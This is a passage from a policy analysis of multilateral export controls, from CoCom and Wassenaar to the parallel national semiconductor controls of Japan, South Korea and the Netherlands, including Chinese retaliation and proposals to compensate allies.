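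On 9 September 1982, a Soviet freighter left Glasgow with six turbines that John Brown, a Scottish engineering company, had built with General Electric rotors and blades (Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* (1982)). The same day, the Commerce Department temporarily barred John Brown from receiving American exports. It issued similar orders against two French companies. The British government had strong domestic reasons not to back down. One peer told the House of Lords that August that unemployment in Clydebank, where John Brown operated, was close to 20 percent (Hansard (1982)).

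The United States gave way in less than five months. On 12 November 1982, Reagan told Thatcher that he was lifting the sanctions (Reagan, 1982, *Reagan letter to Thatcher*). European resistance worked because several large governments acted at once and gave their companies a legal reason to disobey. Britain could order John Brown to defy the ban, but it could not supply the company with General Electric rotors, so a long American ban would still have hurt it.

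Washington kept its legal claim over re-exports despite the allies' objections, and in 1984 Britain had to settle for a consultation arrangement. Between 1983 and early 1986, British officials raised about 20 cases with the Americans. The National Academies panel found businesspeople and officials in every country it visited strongly opposed to the American re-export rules, even though the rules cost foreign companies little at the time and the companies often ignored them.

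### Toshiba and Kongsberg, 1987

In 1987 the public learned that between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had sold the Soviet Union eight computer-controlled machines for milling ships' propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, had supplied the computer controls. American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to detect.

The other CoCom members never voted on these sales because the exporters described the machines to Japanese officials as a simpler model. While investigating Kongsberg, Norwegian police found that the French company Forest-Liné had also sold the Soviets tens of millions of dollars' worth of milling machinery suited to making jet fuselages and turbine blades. Four of its top executives were arrested.

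CoCom's veto could not stop sales that no government reported. CoCom left enforcement entirely to its members, and some put far less effort into it than others. Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* treats the case as evidence of CoCom's shortcomings. The National Academies panel identified a related weakness in sales to third countries, where few members checked foreign buyers before approving a licence or after delivery.

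The Japanese government moved to punish Toshiba, and in 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. Washington penalised these companies directly even though Japan and Norway had agreed to every item on the list. The Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that the affair had also weakened Americans who wanted looser controls and might push policy back towards stricter ones.

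### Neutral states without a vote

Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland stayed out of CoCom to protect their neutrality, so they had no vote on its lists. But they could not ignore the lists, because Sweden and Switzerland made some of the same goods as CoCom members, and Soviet buyers used neutral countries to obtain Western technology. In one case, Soviet agents routed an American VAX computer through South Africa, West Germany and Sweden before American officials intervened.

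In the 1980s a CoCom subcommittee reviewed about 20 outside countries and sorted them by their attitude to the controls. It put Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Ireland among the neutrals that applied some controls. It judged that South Korea shared CoCom's aims but lacked adequate controls, and that Singapore, Malaysia and India did not share those aims and applied few or no controls. Singapore and Malaysia are among the five countries that BIS added to its licence list in November 2026.

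Washington asked governments outside CoCom to stop unauthorised re-exports of goods from CoCom countries, monitor approved goods after they reached the Soviet bloc, control equivalent products made by their own companies and help with enforcement. Under American law, countries that adopted equivalent controls would get the same easier licensing as CoCom members. When the National Academies panel reported, no country had accepted all of these requests. The European neutrals had agreed to control selected goods from CoCom countries, but most of their agreements did not cover goods made by their own companies.

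That was a reasonable bargain for Austria or Sweden. They kept control of their own products and got better access to American technology. In exchange, they enforced part of a list that other governments wrote in secret. If those governments added an item, a neutral state could do little except comply or risk its access.

### Wassenaar

The Soviet collapse removed CoCom's purpose. American specialists had wanted a new system before then, and Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (1991) took the need for change as given. In July 1996 dozens of states, including Russia, established the Wassenaar Arrangement. It has had 42 participating states since India joined in 2017, but China and Taiwan are not among them.

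Wassenaar has one list for weapons and another for dual-use goods. All participants must agree to change either list, so a small state can block a change as easily as a large one. Each participant writes agreed items into its own law and decides its own licence applications, and none can veto another's sale. Governments exchange information on their arms deliveries every six months. The arrangement is not a treaty and names no target country. Some members of Congress doubted from early on that it could coordinate controls against particular countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination*.

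Russia's membership in Wassenaar became a serious obstacle after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2022 and 2023, several governments proposed new controls on quantum computers, chipmaking tools and other technologies, and the Russian delegation objected. Rogowsky (2026), in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge*, explains that these objections also held back the EU's common list.

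Wassenaar would have been poorly suited to the chip controls even if Russia had not been a member. If its participants had listed a lithography machine, the Netherlands would have had to require a licence for it, but could still have granted one to every Chinese customer. The United States wanted its allies to refuse those sales. Taiwan would also have been outside the agreement.

### Parallel national controls

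Governments that had failed to get their proposals through Wassenaar began writing them into national law. Spain added quantum computers to its national list in May 2023, covering those with more than 34 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and a low enough error rate. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their chip tool controls the same year. In 2024 more governments, including Britain, Canada and France, issued controls with closely matching technical limits. The match surprised outside observers, and British officials declined to explain it, citing national security.

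EU law makes this copying easier, because once the European Commission has published one member's national list, the others can require licences for the same items. The Commission first published such a list, Spain's, in October 2023, according to Rogowsky.

The resulting system differs from both of its predecessors:

| | CoCom | Wassenaar | Parallel national controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 by 1991 | 42 | No fixed membership |
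| Target | Soviet bloc and China | No named country | Usually no named country |
| How the list changes | All members agree | All participants agree | Each government acts alone |
| Veto over another state's sale | Yes | No | No |

In one sense, parallel controls need more consent than CoCom did, because they apply in a country only once its own government adopts them. But no government has a right to be consulted. A state that joins late can adopt or reject the existing threshold, and has no meeting at which to argue for a different one. It also cannot object if a partner approves a sale that it had itself refused.

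The Dutch and Japanese governments both imposed controls beyond Wassenaar's list in 2023, although Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter write in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* that the two governments cannot do so. Both still prefer international agreement, which spreads the commercial cost and gives China less reason to single them out.

### The case for a new CoCom

Rogowsky proposes a "Tech Control Alliance", built around the G7, with common lists, shared licensing data and joint diplomacy. The wider argument for a new CoCom for chips has four premises: the members face a common threat, hold nearly all of the supply, share the losses fairly, and each have a vote. If all four hold, a joint system should work better than American pressure, because its members would have fewer reasons to cheat or resist.

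CoCom's members argued constantly about individual goods, but the National Academies panel found that none seriously disputed the Soviet military threat. The allies agree less about China. The EU officially calls China a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival. Rogowsky cites the political scientist Øystein Tunsjø, who argues that the Soviet Union was an overwhelming threat to Western Europe, whereas China is more of a risk, which lets the EU hedge. Japan is much closer to the American view, partly because of its location.

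Washington has not been consistent either. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD sell some less powerful AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the proceeds, and in January 2026 it eased its review policy for Nvidia's H200. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up Chinese customers while Nvidia wins some back. This resembles an old complaint about CoCom, that the United States pushed for the strictest list while requesting more exceptions than any other member. The allies probably share a narrower concern about advanced chips in Chinese weapons, and a new CoCom would have to be built on that concern.

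The strongest premise is that the controlled goods have few suppliers. The National Academies panel thought that CoCom could effectively control only goods that few countries outside it could make, and many items on its long industrial list did not meet that condition. Advanced chipmaking tools easily meet it, and CSIS estimates that China produces about 1 percent of the lithography machines it needs. But this advantage may not last, because in December 2025 China began requiring its chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers.

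The G7 leaves out the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, which are major semiconductor suppliers, and includes Italy and Canada, which have much less to withhold. A CoCom-style body for chips would need all three suppliers from the start, and including Taiwan would set off a diplomatic fight with Beijing before members had agreed on any controls.

Allies do not currently share the losses from export controls fairly. ASML earned 27 percent of its revenue in China in 2025, compared with roughly 16 percent in the United States, according to CSIS. Rogowsky notes that Britain aligned with Washington more easily because it manufactures few chips. Retaliation also falls unevenly. When the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, partly because of American pressure, China retaliated against the company, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants as far away as Mexico.

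CoCom had no mechanism for sharing losses either, but in its first few years American aid far exceeded anything Western Europe could have earned from trade with the East. The United States now imposes tariffs on Europe. A new CoCom could compensate the countries that lose the most. This would be the easiest of the four premises to repair, since it takes only money, but it would be hard to persuade countries that lose nothing from the controls to contribute.

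The National Academies panel wanted CoCom to keep requiring unanimity for adding items to the control list but drop that requirement for removing them. Small members could then still block new controls, but a single government could no longer keep an outdated one in place, as had happened with the China list. The panel also wanted members to trade controlled goods freely with one another while applying common controls to exports outside the group, and it wanted the United States to relax its claims of authority over allied companies.

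American policy has moved away from shared decisions. In trade agreements signed in October 2025, Malaysia and Cambodia promised to align with all unilateral American export controls and to stop their companies from filling the supply gaps those controls create, Rogowsky reports. Neither country gained a vote on the controls. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the American order on Anthropic's models cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning in June 2026. Pax Silica brings many of the right countries together, but only under a non-binding declaration.

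Washington may also lack the people to negotiate anything more ambitious. According to CSIS, BIS has restricted staff travel to Wassenaar and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements. It is unclear whether Brussels or the national governments would cast Europe's vote.

The United States would gain something from giving its allies a real vote. Allied governments would have more reason to enforce controls they had helped write, and could close gaps that American law reaches only by threatening allied companies. But the United States would have to accept losing some votes, and CoCom's history suggests it would not. It kept its own stricter rules throughout the Cold War and used them when the allies refused to follow over the pipeline. Congress has even less reason to share the decision now, because the MATCH Act offers a way to impose the same controls without asking the allies.

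## Adopting matching controls and paying for them

An ally with no vote on American controls still decides what goes into its own laws. Alignment means that a state adopts domestic controls that match those of the United States. When Tokyo Electron asks the Japanese trade ministry for permission to send a listed machine to China, it is following a rule that Japanese ministers wrote and could repeal. Samsung, by contrast, is obeying an American rule when it asks BIS for permission to send memory from South Korea to China, and the South Korean government has not adopted a control of its own.

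### Why governments align

Governments can adopt the same rule for different reasons. Some share the American view that advanced chips will strengthen China's military. Others mainly want to keep buying American technology, or expect Washington to impose the rule anyway and would rather have their own officials decide on licences. A government may also want Beijing to think it had no choice, so that Beijing blames the United States. Most governments probably have more than one of these motives.

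Public statements do little to distinguish governments' motives for adopting matching controls, because a minister will talk about international peace in every case. German officials told Allen and Goldston that Germany began controlling some dry-etching and wafer-inspection equipment in July 2024 to align with the American rules. The officials were unusually frank about what Germany copied, but they did not explain why.

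Timing and behaviour are better evidence of a government's motive. A government that shares the threat assessment was probably worried before Washington asked, and it should keep its controls when Washington loosens its own. If a government wants access to technology, its controls should follow American offers and weaken when the offers stop. A government that only wants to avoid an imposed rule will tend to adopt the minimum that earns an exemption, close to the deadline. One that wants to look coerced has a reason to complain publicly about American pressure, or to pass no law and let the American rule apply.

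### Japan's equipment controls

At the end of January 2023, news organisations reported that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China. Two weeks later, a journalist asked Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, why Japan would do this when China had bought 33 percent of Japan's tool exports in fiscal 2021. The journalist also blamed an earlier chip agreement with Washington for crushing Japan's industry.

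*Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), published by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, records Nishimura's reply that Japan had not decided on any new restrictions and that Japanese companies had not reported a significant direct impact from the American rules. He pointed to 1.3 trillion yen (about $10 billion at the time) of public support for advanced chips and said that no country could make such an investment alone. Japan planned to rebuild its chip industry with American and European partners, which gave it a reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

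On 31 March the ministry announced controls on 23 types of equipment, from wafer-cleaning tools to immersion lithography machines. The statement mentioned neither China nor the United States, according to the BBC's *US-China chip war*. Nishimura told reporters that Japan had not coordinated the move with the American restrictions and that "we do not have one particular country in mind". His first claim is hard to believe, because CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023) describes talks on export controls between BIS and the Japanese ministry under an existing partnership. Japan's foreign minister was due in Beijing that weekend, so the government had an immediate reason to avoid naming China.

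The ministry took public comments until 29 April, issued the final rules on 23 May and brought them into force on 23 July. Their neutral wording did have some legal effect, because they require a licence for every destination, as CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) points out. But exporters do not need separate approval for each shipment to the United States and some other countries that raise fewer security concerns, according to Arab News Japan. Japan can therefore tell Beijing that the same list applies to everyone and still examine each Chinese order individually.

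In the first three quarters of 2024, China bought around half of the chipmaking equipment that Japan sold. That share was clearly higher than in 2021, although the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. It probably rose because the controls covered fairly advanced tools while Chinese factories were buying large numbers of less advanced ones. The 33 percent in the journalist's question therefore measured the sales at risk, and Japanese companies lost far less.

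American pressure continued because those sales did. In October 2024 the two leading members of the House of Representatives' China committee wrote to the Japanese ambassador asking for "urgent action" on the flow of tools. By then Japan had added scanning electron microscopes, which engineers use to inspect chips, and technology for the newest transistor design to its export controls. In January 2025 it proposed controlling another 21 items, including equipment for testing and measuring chips, and added 42 names to its list of foreign organisations that exporters must treat with caution. A month later Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba and President Trump agreed to keep discussing how to align their export controls.

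Japan has continued to tighten its controls since then. Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained*, a guide from a Japanese software company, counts four rounds between July 2023 and February 2026. The latest round covers equipment containing field-programmable gate arrays, chips that customers can reconfigure after buying them. The government opened another proposal for comment on 19 October 2026.

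This record fits a shared view of the threat better than it fits simple obedience to Washington. In 2021, before the American controls, the trade ministry was already writing about keeping Japan "strategically essential" in the contest between Washington and Beijing. Arab News Japan linked the 2023 controls to China's military pressure on nearby Taiwan. BIS exempted Japan by name from its December 2024 tool rules, and Japan kept adding controls even though it did not need them to keep the exemption. Japan's February 2026 round took effect a month after Washington relaxed its review policy for Nvidia's H200, although Japanese officials had probably drafted the round earlier.

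Fear of an imposed rule may explain more of the October 2026 proposal, because the MATCH Act was before Congress by then. Access to American partners mattered to Nishimura in 2023, by his own account. Little suggests that Japan wanted to look coerced, since its minister denied any American role.

Japan agrees with Washington more about which goods are sensitive than about how many sales to refuse, since it is reportedly reluctant to refuse Chinese applications by default. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Sojun Park (2026), a political scientist at MIT, writes that the United States persuaded Japan to act, and that some policymakers and business leaders in Tokyo worried about provoking Beijing and hurting companies with many Chinese customers.

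### Britain and Canada

The controls that Britain and Canada adopted in 2024 on chip and quantum technologies cost them few sales, because neither has a toolmaker near the size of ASML or Tokyo Electron.

Because matching the controls cost these governments almost nothing, their alignment is poor evidence of motive. A government would adopt such a rule if it feared China, wanted American goodwill or simply preferred to match its partners. Alignment also brought a small practical reward in September 2024, when BIS waived its licence requirement on these technologies for allies that had already adopted equivalent controls, making it easier for their companies to buy from American suppliers.

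Britain's history suggests that sales matter a lot in decisions about export controls. It abandoned CoCom's stricter China list in 1957, when its traders wanted to sell to China, but it had little chip trade with China to protect when it aligned with its allies' controls in 2024. Its view of China had also changed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of lost sales, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that allies with more sales to lose will follow Britain.

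Matching controls in countries like Britain and Canada keep Chinese buyers from using suppliers there to get around another country's list, and keep research groups from exporting technology before anyone has built an industry on it. But they cannot cut off much of what China currently buys.

### South Korea's plants in China

South Korea has much more to lose. SK Hynix and Samsung together committed over $20 billion in 2020 and 2021 to buying or building plants in Dalian and Xi'an, China. In 2022 about 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to Chinese customers, according to Allen and Goldston. That figure overstates the dependence on Chinese demand, because it includes chips for companies such as Apple that assemble their products in China.

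Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China expose South Korea to tool controls as a buyer as well as a seller, which makes it vulnerable in a way that Japan is not. If Tokyo Electron loses a Chinese customer, it can try to sell the machine elsewhere. Samsung cannot move a factory, and a memory plant needs new tools and spare parts to stay competitive. In October 2023 BIS gave both South Korean companies standing permission to supply their Chinese plants, then withdrew it from the end of 2025. Since then, the plants have needed licences that Washington can refuse.

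Allen and Goldston attribute Seoul's reluctance to adopt controls like the Japanese or Dutch ones to its export-dependent economy and fear of Chinese retaliation. Wonho Yeon, a South Korean scholar, wanted more but quiet coordination with Washington in his essay for a CSIS (2023) collection.

Seoul restricts the spread of chip technology mostly under a law against industrial espionage. The law lists 76 "national core technologies", and a company needs the trade ministry's approval to export any of them. In September 2024 police arrested two former Samsung employees on suspicion of trying to steal trade secrets, reportedly worth $3.2 billion, for a Chinese chipmaker. South Korea thus has its own reasons to keep chip technology from China. It can describe its restrictions as protecting its companies, which is probably easier for Beijing to accept than a control that serves American strategy.

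Letting the American rule apply has a similar diplomatic advantage. When BIS extended its product rules to South Korean tools and high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Seoul could tell Beijing that the decision was Washington's. It is unclear whether Seoul planned this, since business pressure and slow legislation would have had the same result. The disadvantage is that BIS decides on the licences.

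ITIF's *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025) argues that Seoul should align with its allies anyway and ban transfers of technology with military potential. ITIF expects better access to allied markets to "gradually offset" any fall in exports to China. The United States overtook China as South Korea's largest export market in 2023, which gives this some support, but that ranking covers all goods, not just chips. Sales to new American customers also would not recover the money already invested in Dalian and Xi'an. South Korea would take the losses before any gains, and the gains would depend on its allies.

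### What China has done in return

Chinese officials have repeatedly threatened countries that were considering joining the American controls. After Japan's proposal of January 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said that it reserved the right to take "necessary measures". The heaviest measures against Japan came a year later, after something else had happened. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. China then slowed its shipments of some critical minerals to Japan, as The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) reports, and took these formal steps:

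| Date in 2026 | Measure | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | Ban on dual-use exports to Japan for military users and uses | Japan's military build-up |
| 7 January | Anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane | Low prices harming Chinese producers |
| 24 February | 20 Japanese entities barred from receiving dual-use goods, 20 more on a watch list | "Remilitarization" and nuclear ambitions |
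| 29 June | Another 20 barred and 20 on the watch list | The same |
| 8 September | Cash deposits of 80.8 to 99.2 percent on dichlorosilane imports | Preliminary finding of dumping |

The two rounds of listings covered 80 entities, 40 each time. Chinese exporters may not send dual-use goods to entities on the stricter list, and foreign companies may not pass Chinese-made dual-use goods on to them. China is therefore now claiming the same kind of authority over goods abroad that allies dispute when Washington claims it. To supply a company on the watch list, an exporter must submit a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods will not help Japan's military, and the ministry has no deadline to respond, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026).

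These listings are a response to the dispute over Taiwan, or to Japan's military policy more generally. MOFCOM (2026) gave remilitarisation as the reason and did not mention chip controls. The entities it named include a Mitsubishi shipbuilder, Subaru and the National Institute for Defense Studies, none of them a chip toolmaker. In Chinese state media, *Export curbs issued against Japanese entities with military connections* (Wang, 2026) described the February listings as a signal to Japan to withdraw its remarks on Taiwan. Official Chinese explanations are not neutral evidence, but this one fits the targets and the timing. Nothing similar followed Japan's chip controls of July 2023.

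The dichlorosilane case is harder to classify. Chipmakers use this chemical to form thin films of silicon and other materials on a wafer, and Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade they need. Chinese importers must now pay customs a deposit of 99.2 percent on purchases from Shin-Etsu Chemical, or $992,000 on a $1 million order. The rate is 80.8 percent for Denal Silane, a joint venture between a Japanese company and the French company Air Liquide, according to The Next Web's *China put a 99.2% duty on a chemical chip fabs need* (2026). The deposits are provisional, and China has not yet made a final ruling.

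Officially, the case is an ordinary trade complaint. A Chinese producer, Tangshan Sanfu, told the ministry that Japanese prices fell by 31 percent between 2022 and 2024. TrendForce (2026) reports that, by the company's figures, Japanese suppliers held an average of nearly 72 percent of the Chinese market over those years. Tangshan Sanfu probably began gathering this evidence before Takaichi spoke. But the ministry opened the investigation one day after it restricted dual-use exports to Japan, and Jiji Press' *China Imposes Antidumping Measure on Chip Material from Japan* describes the deposits as apparently part of a pressure campaign.

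Taiwan therefore looks like the best explanation for the timing, while China's wish to make its own chip materials explains the choice of product. The foreign chip controls contributed indirectly by giving Beijing a stronger reason to want domestic suppliers. The deposits hurt Chinese chip factories that have relied on the Japanese product, but a government would be more willing to accept that harm if it wanted to build up a local producer.

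China's clearest responses to the chip controls have not singled out Japan. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, attributes China's April 2025 licensing requirement for rare earth exports to the American controls. The requirement applies worldwide, so companies in allied countries need licences too. China may have avoided retaliating directly against Japan's chip controls because its chipmakers still wanted Japanese tools. If so, the lack of direct retaliation is weak evidence of how China would respond to a complete Japanese ban.

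### Should Washington compensate its allies?

Park argues that Washington has to acknowledge and offset the uneven costs of its AI export controls. The controls work only if the countries that make memory chips and chipmaking tools cooperate. Those countries' companies earn a lot in China, so their governments face constant pressure to relax the controls. Park thinks this pressure is harder to manage when American policy is uncertain, citing the Trump administration's internal disagreements over selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China. A Japanese minister who has asked a toolmaker to give up Chinese customers needs to be able to say that Washington is asking the same of American companies and that someone will share the loss.

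China Focus' *The Alliance Tax* (2026) adds that the cost to allies rises as China adapts and retaliates, while the strategic benefit becomes less certain. A government that considered the cost manageable in 2023 might not think so in 2026.

The United States could compensate allies without cash by lowering tariffs, promising to buy from allied toolmakers or giving allies more reliable access to accelerators. ITIF's proposal for South Korea takes this approach, with market access as the compensation.

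The main objection is that offsets reward delay. Suppose two countries would each lose $1 billion a year in sales by matching an American control. One joins immediately, while the other refuses for three years, until Washington offers it $1 billion a year to join. By then the early joiner has lost $3 billion, and the other country has lost nothing and may have won some of the early joiner's customers. Japan would have good reason to resent South Korea getting such a deal. At the next American request, every ally would wait for an offer.

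Washington could avoid this by compensating countries for their losses instead of paying them to sign. It would publish a formula in advance and apply it from the day each country adopted the control, even for countries that had already adopted it. The early joiner in the example would then get its $3 billion, and holding out would earn nothing extra. But the formula removes the incentive to wait only if it covers the whole loss. At 60 percent, the early joiner still loses $400 million a year that the other country keeps by holding out. Compensation would probably have to come with a deadline or a lower rate for latecomers, which would put some pressure on countries to join.

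Measuring the loss would also be difficult. The share of Japan's tool sales going to China rose after Japan's controls took effect, so its companies would have to show how much more they would have sold without them. Compensating for Chinese retaliation would be even harder. If Washington promised to cover it, Tokyo would have a reason to attribute the dichlorosilane deposits to chip controls, though the evidence points more to the dispute over Taiwan, and Beijing could raise the cost to the United States at any time. A workable scheme would probably cover only lost sales of listed goods.

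Triolo doubts that the controls are worth the costs they already impose. He argues that BIS never did a cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 rules, and that the rules have sped up China's efforts to replace foreign suppliers. He wants narrower controls with regularly updated thresholds, which would reduce losses rather than compensate for them. Allied toolmakers would benefit most if BIS dropped controls on less advanced equipment, but American officials worry about this equipment because Chinese factories can use some of it to make advanced chips.

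Allied governments also have reason to doubt that an American promise would last. Congress would have to fund cash payments every year, and a president can reverse a tariff cut quickly. So far Japan has mostly supported its chip industry with its own money, including the 1.3 trillion yen that Nishimura announced.

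## Negotiating the terms: the Netherlands, 2022 to 2024

The Dutch government spent two years negotiating with Washington over which lithography machines ASML could sell to China, when the restrictions would start and who would issue the licences. Japan, meanwhile, kept adding to its controls with little open disagreement with Washington. The Dutch negotiations are the best-documented case of an ally trying to shape the controls, because members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, questioned ministers about them repeatedly and former officials from both governments have since given interviews.

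The Dutch gained time for ASML and, in the end, kept the licensing decisions in The Hague, but they lost the argument over which machines the controls would cover.

### ASML and its American roots

The electronics company Philips and ASM International founded ASML in 1984 with help from the Dutch economics ministry, and in the early years government subsidies covered about half of its research budget. Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, describes how the company then got ahead with American help. (Dylan is a researcher at Harvard who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute.)

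In 1996 Congress cut the Energy Department's funding for research on EUV light, and Intel set up a consortium to continue the work. ASML formed its own consortium with Zeiss in 1998, and the two groups merged a year later. Trade tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. ASML received a licence to use the American patents, and in 2001 it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which also held a licence. Since then no other lithography company has had access to those patents.

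ASML is Dutch, but American law can apply to it in several ways. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light source for EUV machines in San Diego, another subsidiary develops inspection tools in San Jose, and its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut.

ASML's older DUV immersion machines were the subject of the negotiations. It dominates that market as well, although Nikon also makes them.

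### A tenth of a nanometre

The Dutch and American rules distinguish between DUV machines mainly by two measurements. The first is the smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure, which regulators calculate with a simple formula:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. An immersion machine has a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises its aperture to about 1.35. With 193-nanometre light, its smallest feature is therefore about 36 nanometres, compared with about 52 for a dry machine with an aperture of 0.93. Both governments set the limit at 45 nanometres, which covers immersion machines but not dry ones.

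Advanced chips need finer patterns than 36 nanometres. A factory without EUV machines can still make them by splitting one layer into two or more exposures, each printing some of the lines. This technique, called multipatterning, works only if every exposure is aligned almost exactly. If the second set of lines is slightly out of place, it may touch the first and ruin the chip.

The second measurement, overlay, describes this accuracy. The Dutch rule defines "dedicated chuck overlay" as how precisely a machine aligns a new pattern with one the same machine already printed on the wafer. A lower number means better alignment. Bits&Chips (2023) explained that multipatterning was China's only way to make advanced chips at home, and pointed to a new Huawei phone that reportedly contained a 7-nanometre chip.

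| Machines | Overlay | Who required a licence |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | No overlay test | The Hague, with sales restricted since 2019 |
| NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i | 1.50 nm or less | The Hague, from September 2023 |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i | Above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Washington, from November 2023, for advanced Chinese factories; The Hague, from September 2024, for any buyer outside the EU |

Much of the dispute concerned one machine, the NXT:1980Di. ASML launched it in 2015, and the South China Morning Post described it as a workhorse for many Chinese factories, both advanced and less advanced. ASML specifies its overlay as 1.6 nanometres or less, so it fell just outside the first Dutch threshold of 1.50 nanometres. Multipatterning is also possible above 1.50 nanometres, so the threshold is best understood as a line between two generations of ASML products.

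### The EUV decision of 2019

ASML says its EUV sales have been restricted since 2019. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has never let the company ship these machines to Chinese customers, according to *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a Reuters report reposted by XM.

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, gave a different account in November 2022. She told the Tweede Kamer during question time that EUV machines were on the Wassenaar list and that the restriction did not come from a bilateral deal with the United States. Both accounts can be true, because Wassenaar obliged the Netherlands only to require an export licence. Refusing every Chinese buyer was a separate Dutch choice, which Washington had lobbied for.

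Without EUV machines, Chinese factories turned to multipatterning on DUV machines, which made DUV machines the obvious next target for export controls. The EUV decision also left the Dutch with a grievance. ASML was giving up sales while American companies such as Lam Research still sold China the etching and deposition tools that multipatterning needs, which helped Chinese factories manage without EUV.

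On 18 December 2020 the Dutch cabinet adopted a broader framework for chip exports with three goals: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, to avoid unwanted strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards. The cabinet told parliament only in confidence, and Schreinemacher described the framework publicly two years later in a letter published as the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022) ("arms export policy"). Officials used the framework to help assess licence applications, but ASML did not yet need a licence to sell a DUV machine.

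### Washington moves first

In July 2022 Bloomberg reported that the US deputy commerce secretary, Don Graves, had asked Schreinemacher on 1 June to ban sales of older DUV machines to China. When the MP Dassen asked about this, she said the conversation was confidential. But she answered "yes" when he asked whether the government was allowing for other motives behind the proposal, especially economic ones (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen* (2022)).

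The United States then acted alone on 7 October 2022. Its rules covered 11 types of American chipmaking tools and the work of American citizens in advanced Chinese factories. Schreinemacher told parliament that the rules affected Dutch companies only indirectly, through American subsidiaries and staff. The direct losses fell on American toolmakers, and Lam Research had the most to lose.

American officials presented those losses as a gesture to allies. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said that month that allies kept telling Washington to have "skin in the game", and called the rules a "down payment". The rules also addressed the Dutch complaint about etching and deposition tools. In a written question two years later, Dassen claimed that Washington had included American etching technology only after Dutch companies pushed for it. Minister Reinette Klever neither confirmed nor denied this in her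 reply, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen* (2024).

In November Schreinemacher said publicly that the United States could not simply impose changes on the Netherlands, "because the Americans need us too". The MP Koekkoek doubted in parliament that the Dutch position was that strong and urged her to negotiate as part of the EU. Schreinemacher was wary, saying that if Dutch technology became part of a common European negotiating package, the EU might give away DUV technology in its talks with Washington. She also pointed out that Germany was part of ASML's supplier network but did not have the technology itself. Negotiating alone protected Dutch interests from other Europeans, but it also left the Netherlands without their support in dealing with the United States.

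On 12 December 2022 the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported an agreement to restrict exports. Eight days later, the government told the Tweede Kamer that no policy change was under way "at this moment" (*Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma*, 2022).

### The unpublished deal and the first Dutch rule

President Biden raised DUV machines with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, concluded a deal with the Dutch that neither government has published. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* explains that Washington needed the Dutch and Japanese to restrict the types of tools that American companies do not make, and to keep their own companies from replacing the American tools that China could no longer buy.

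On 8 March Schreinemacher announced controls in a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). She mentioned neither the deal nor China, though she wrote that talks with international partners had also shown the need for some additional national controls. She called the choice of technologies "surgical". The Netherlands would propose the same controls to Wassenaar, but she thought agreement unlikely because Russia could block it. She also doubted that many EU members would copy the Dutch list soon, since few of them had any such equipment to control.

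ASML did not yet know exactly what the government would restrict. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), the company noted that it had no definition of "most advanced" and assumed, correctly, that it meant the NXT:2000i and later models. It also expected no material effect on its finances. China's ambassador, Tan Jian, told a Dutch newspaper that China "won't just swallow this".

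The minister signed the rule on 23 June, and the government published it in the Staatscourant, its official gazette, on 30 June as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). Dylan dates the controls to June, but the licence requirement began on 1 September, so ASML could ship freely for two more months. The rule covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, some deposition equipment, and specially designed parts, software and technology. It applied to every destination outside the EU, so the government's announcement, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), could describe it as "country-neutral".

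Officials expected 24 licence applications at first and then 20 a year. They estimated the initial paperwork costs for business at no more than 334,000 euros. Article 5 of the rule let the minister withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign or security policy, a power that became important within months.

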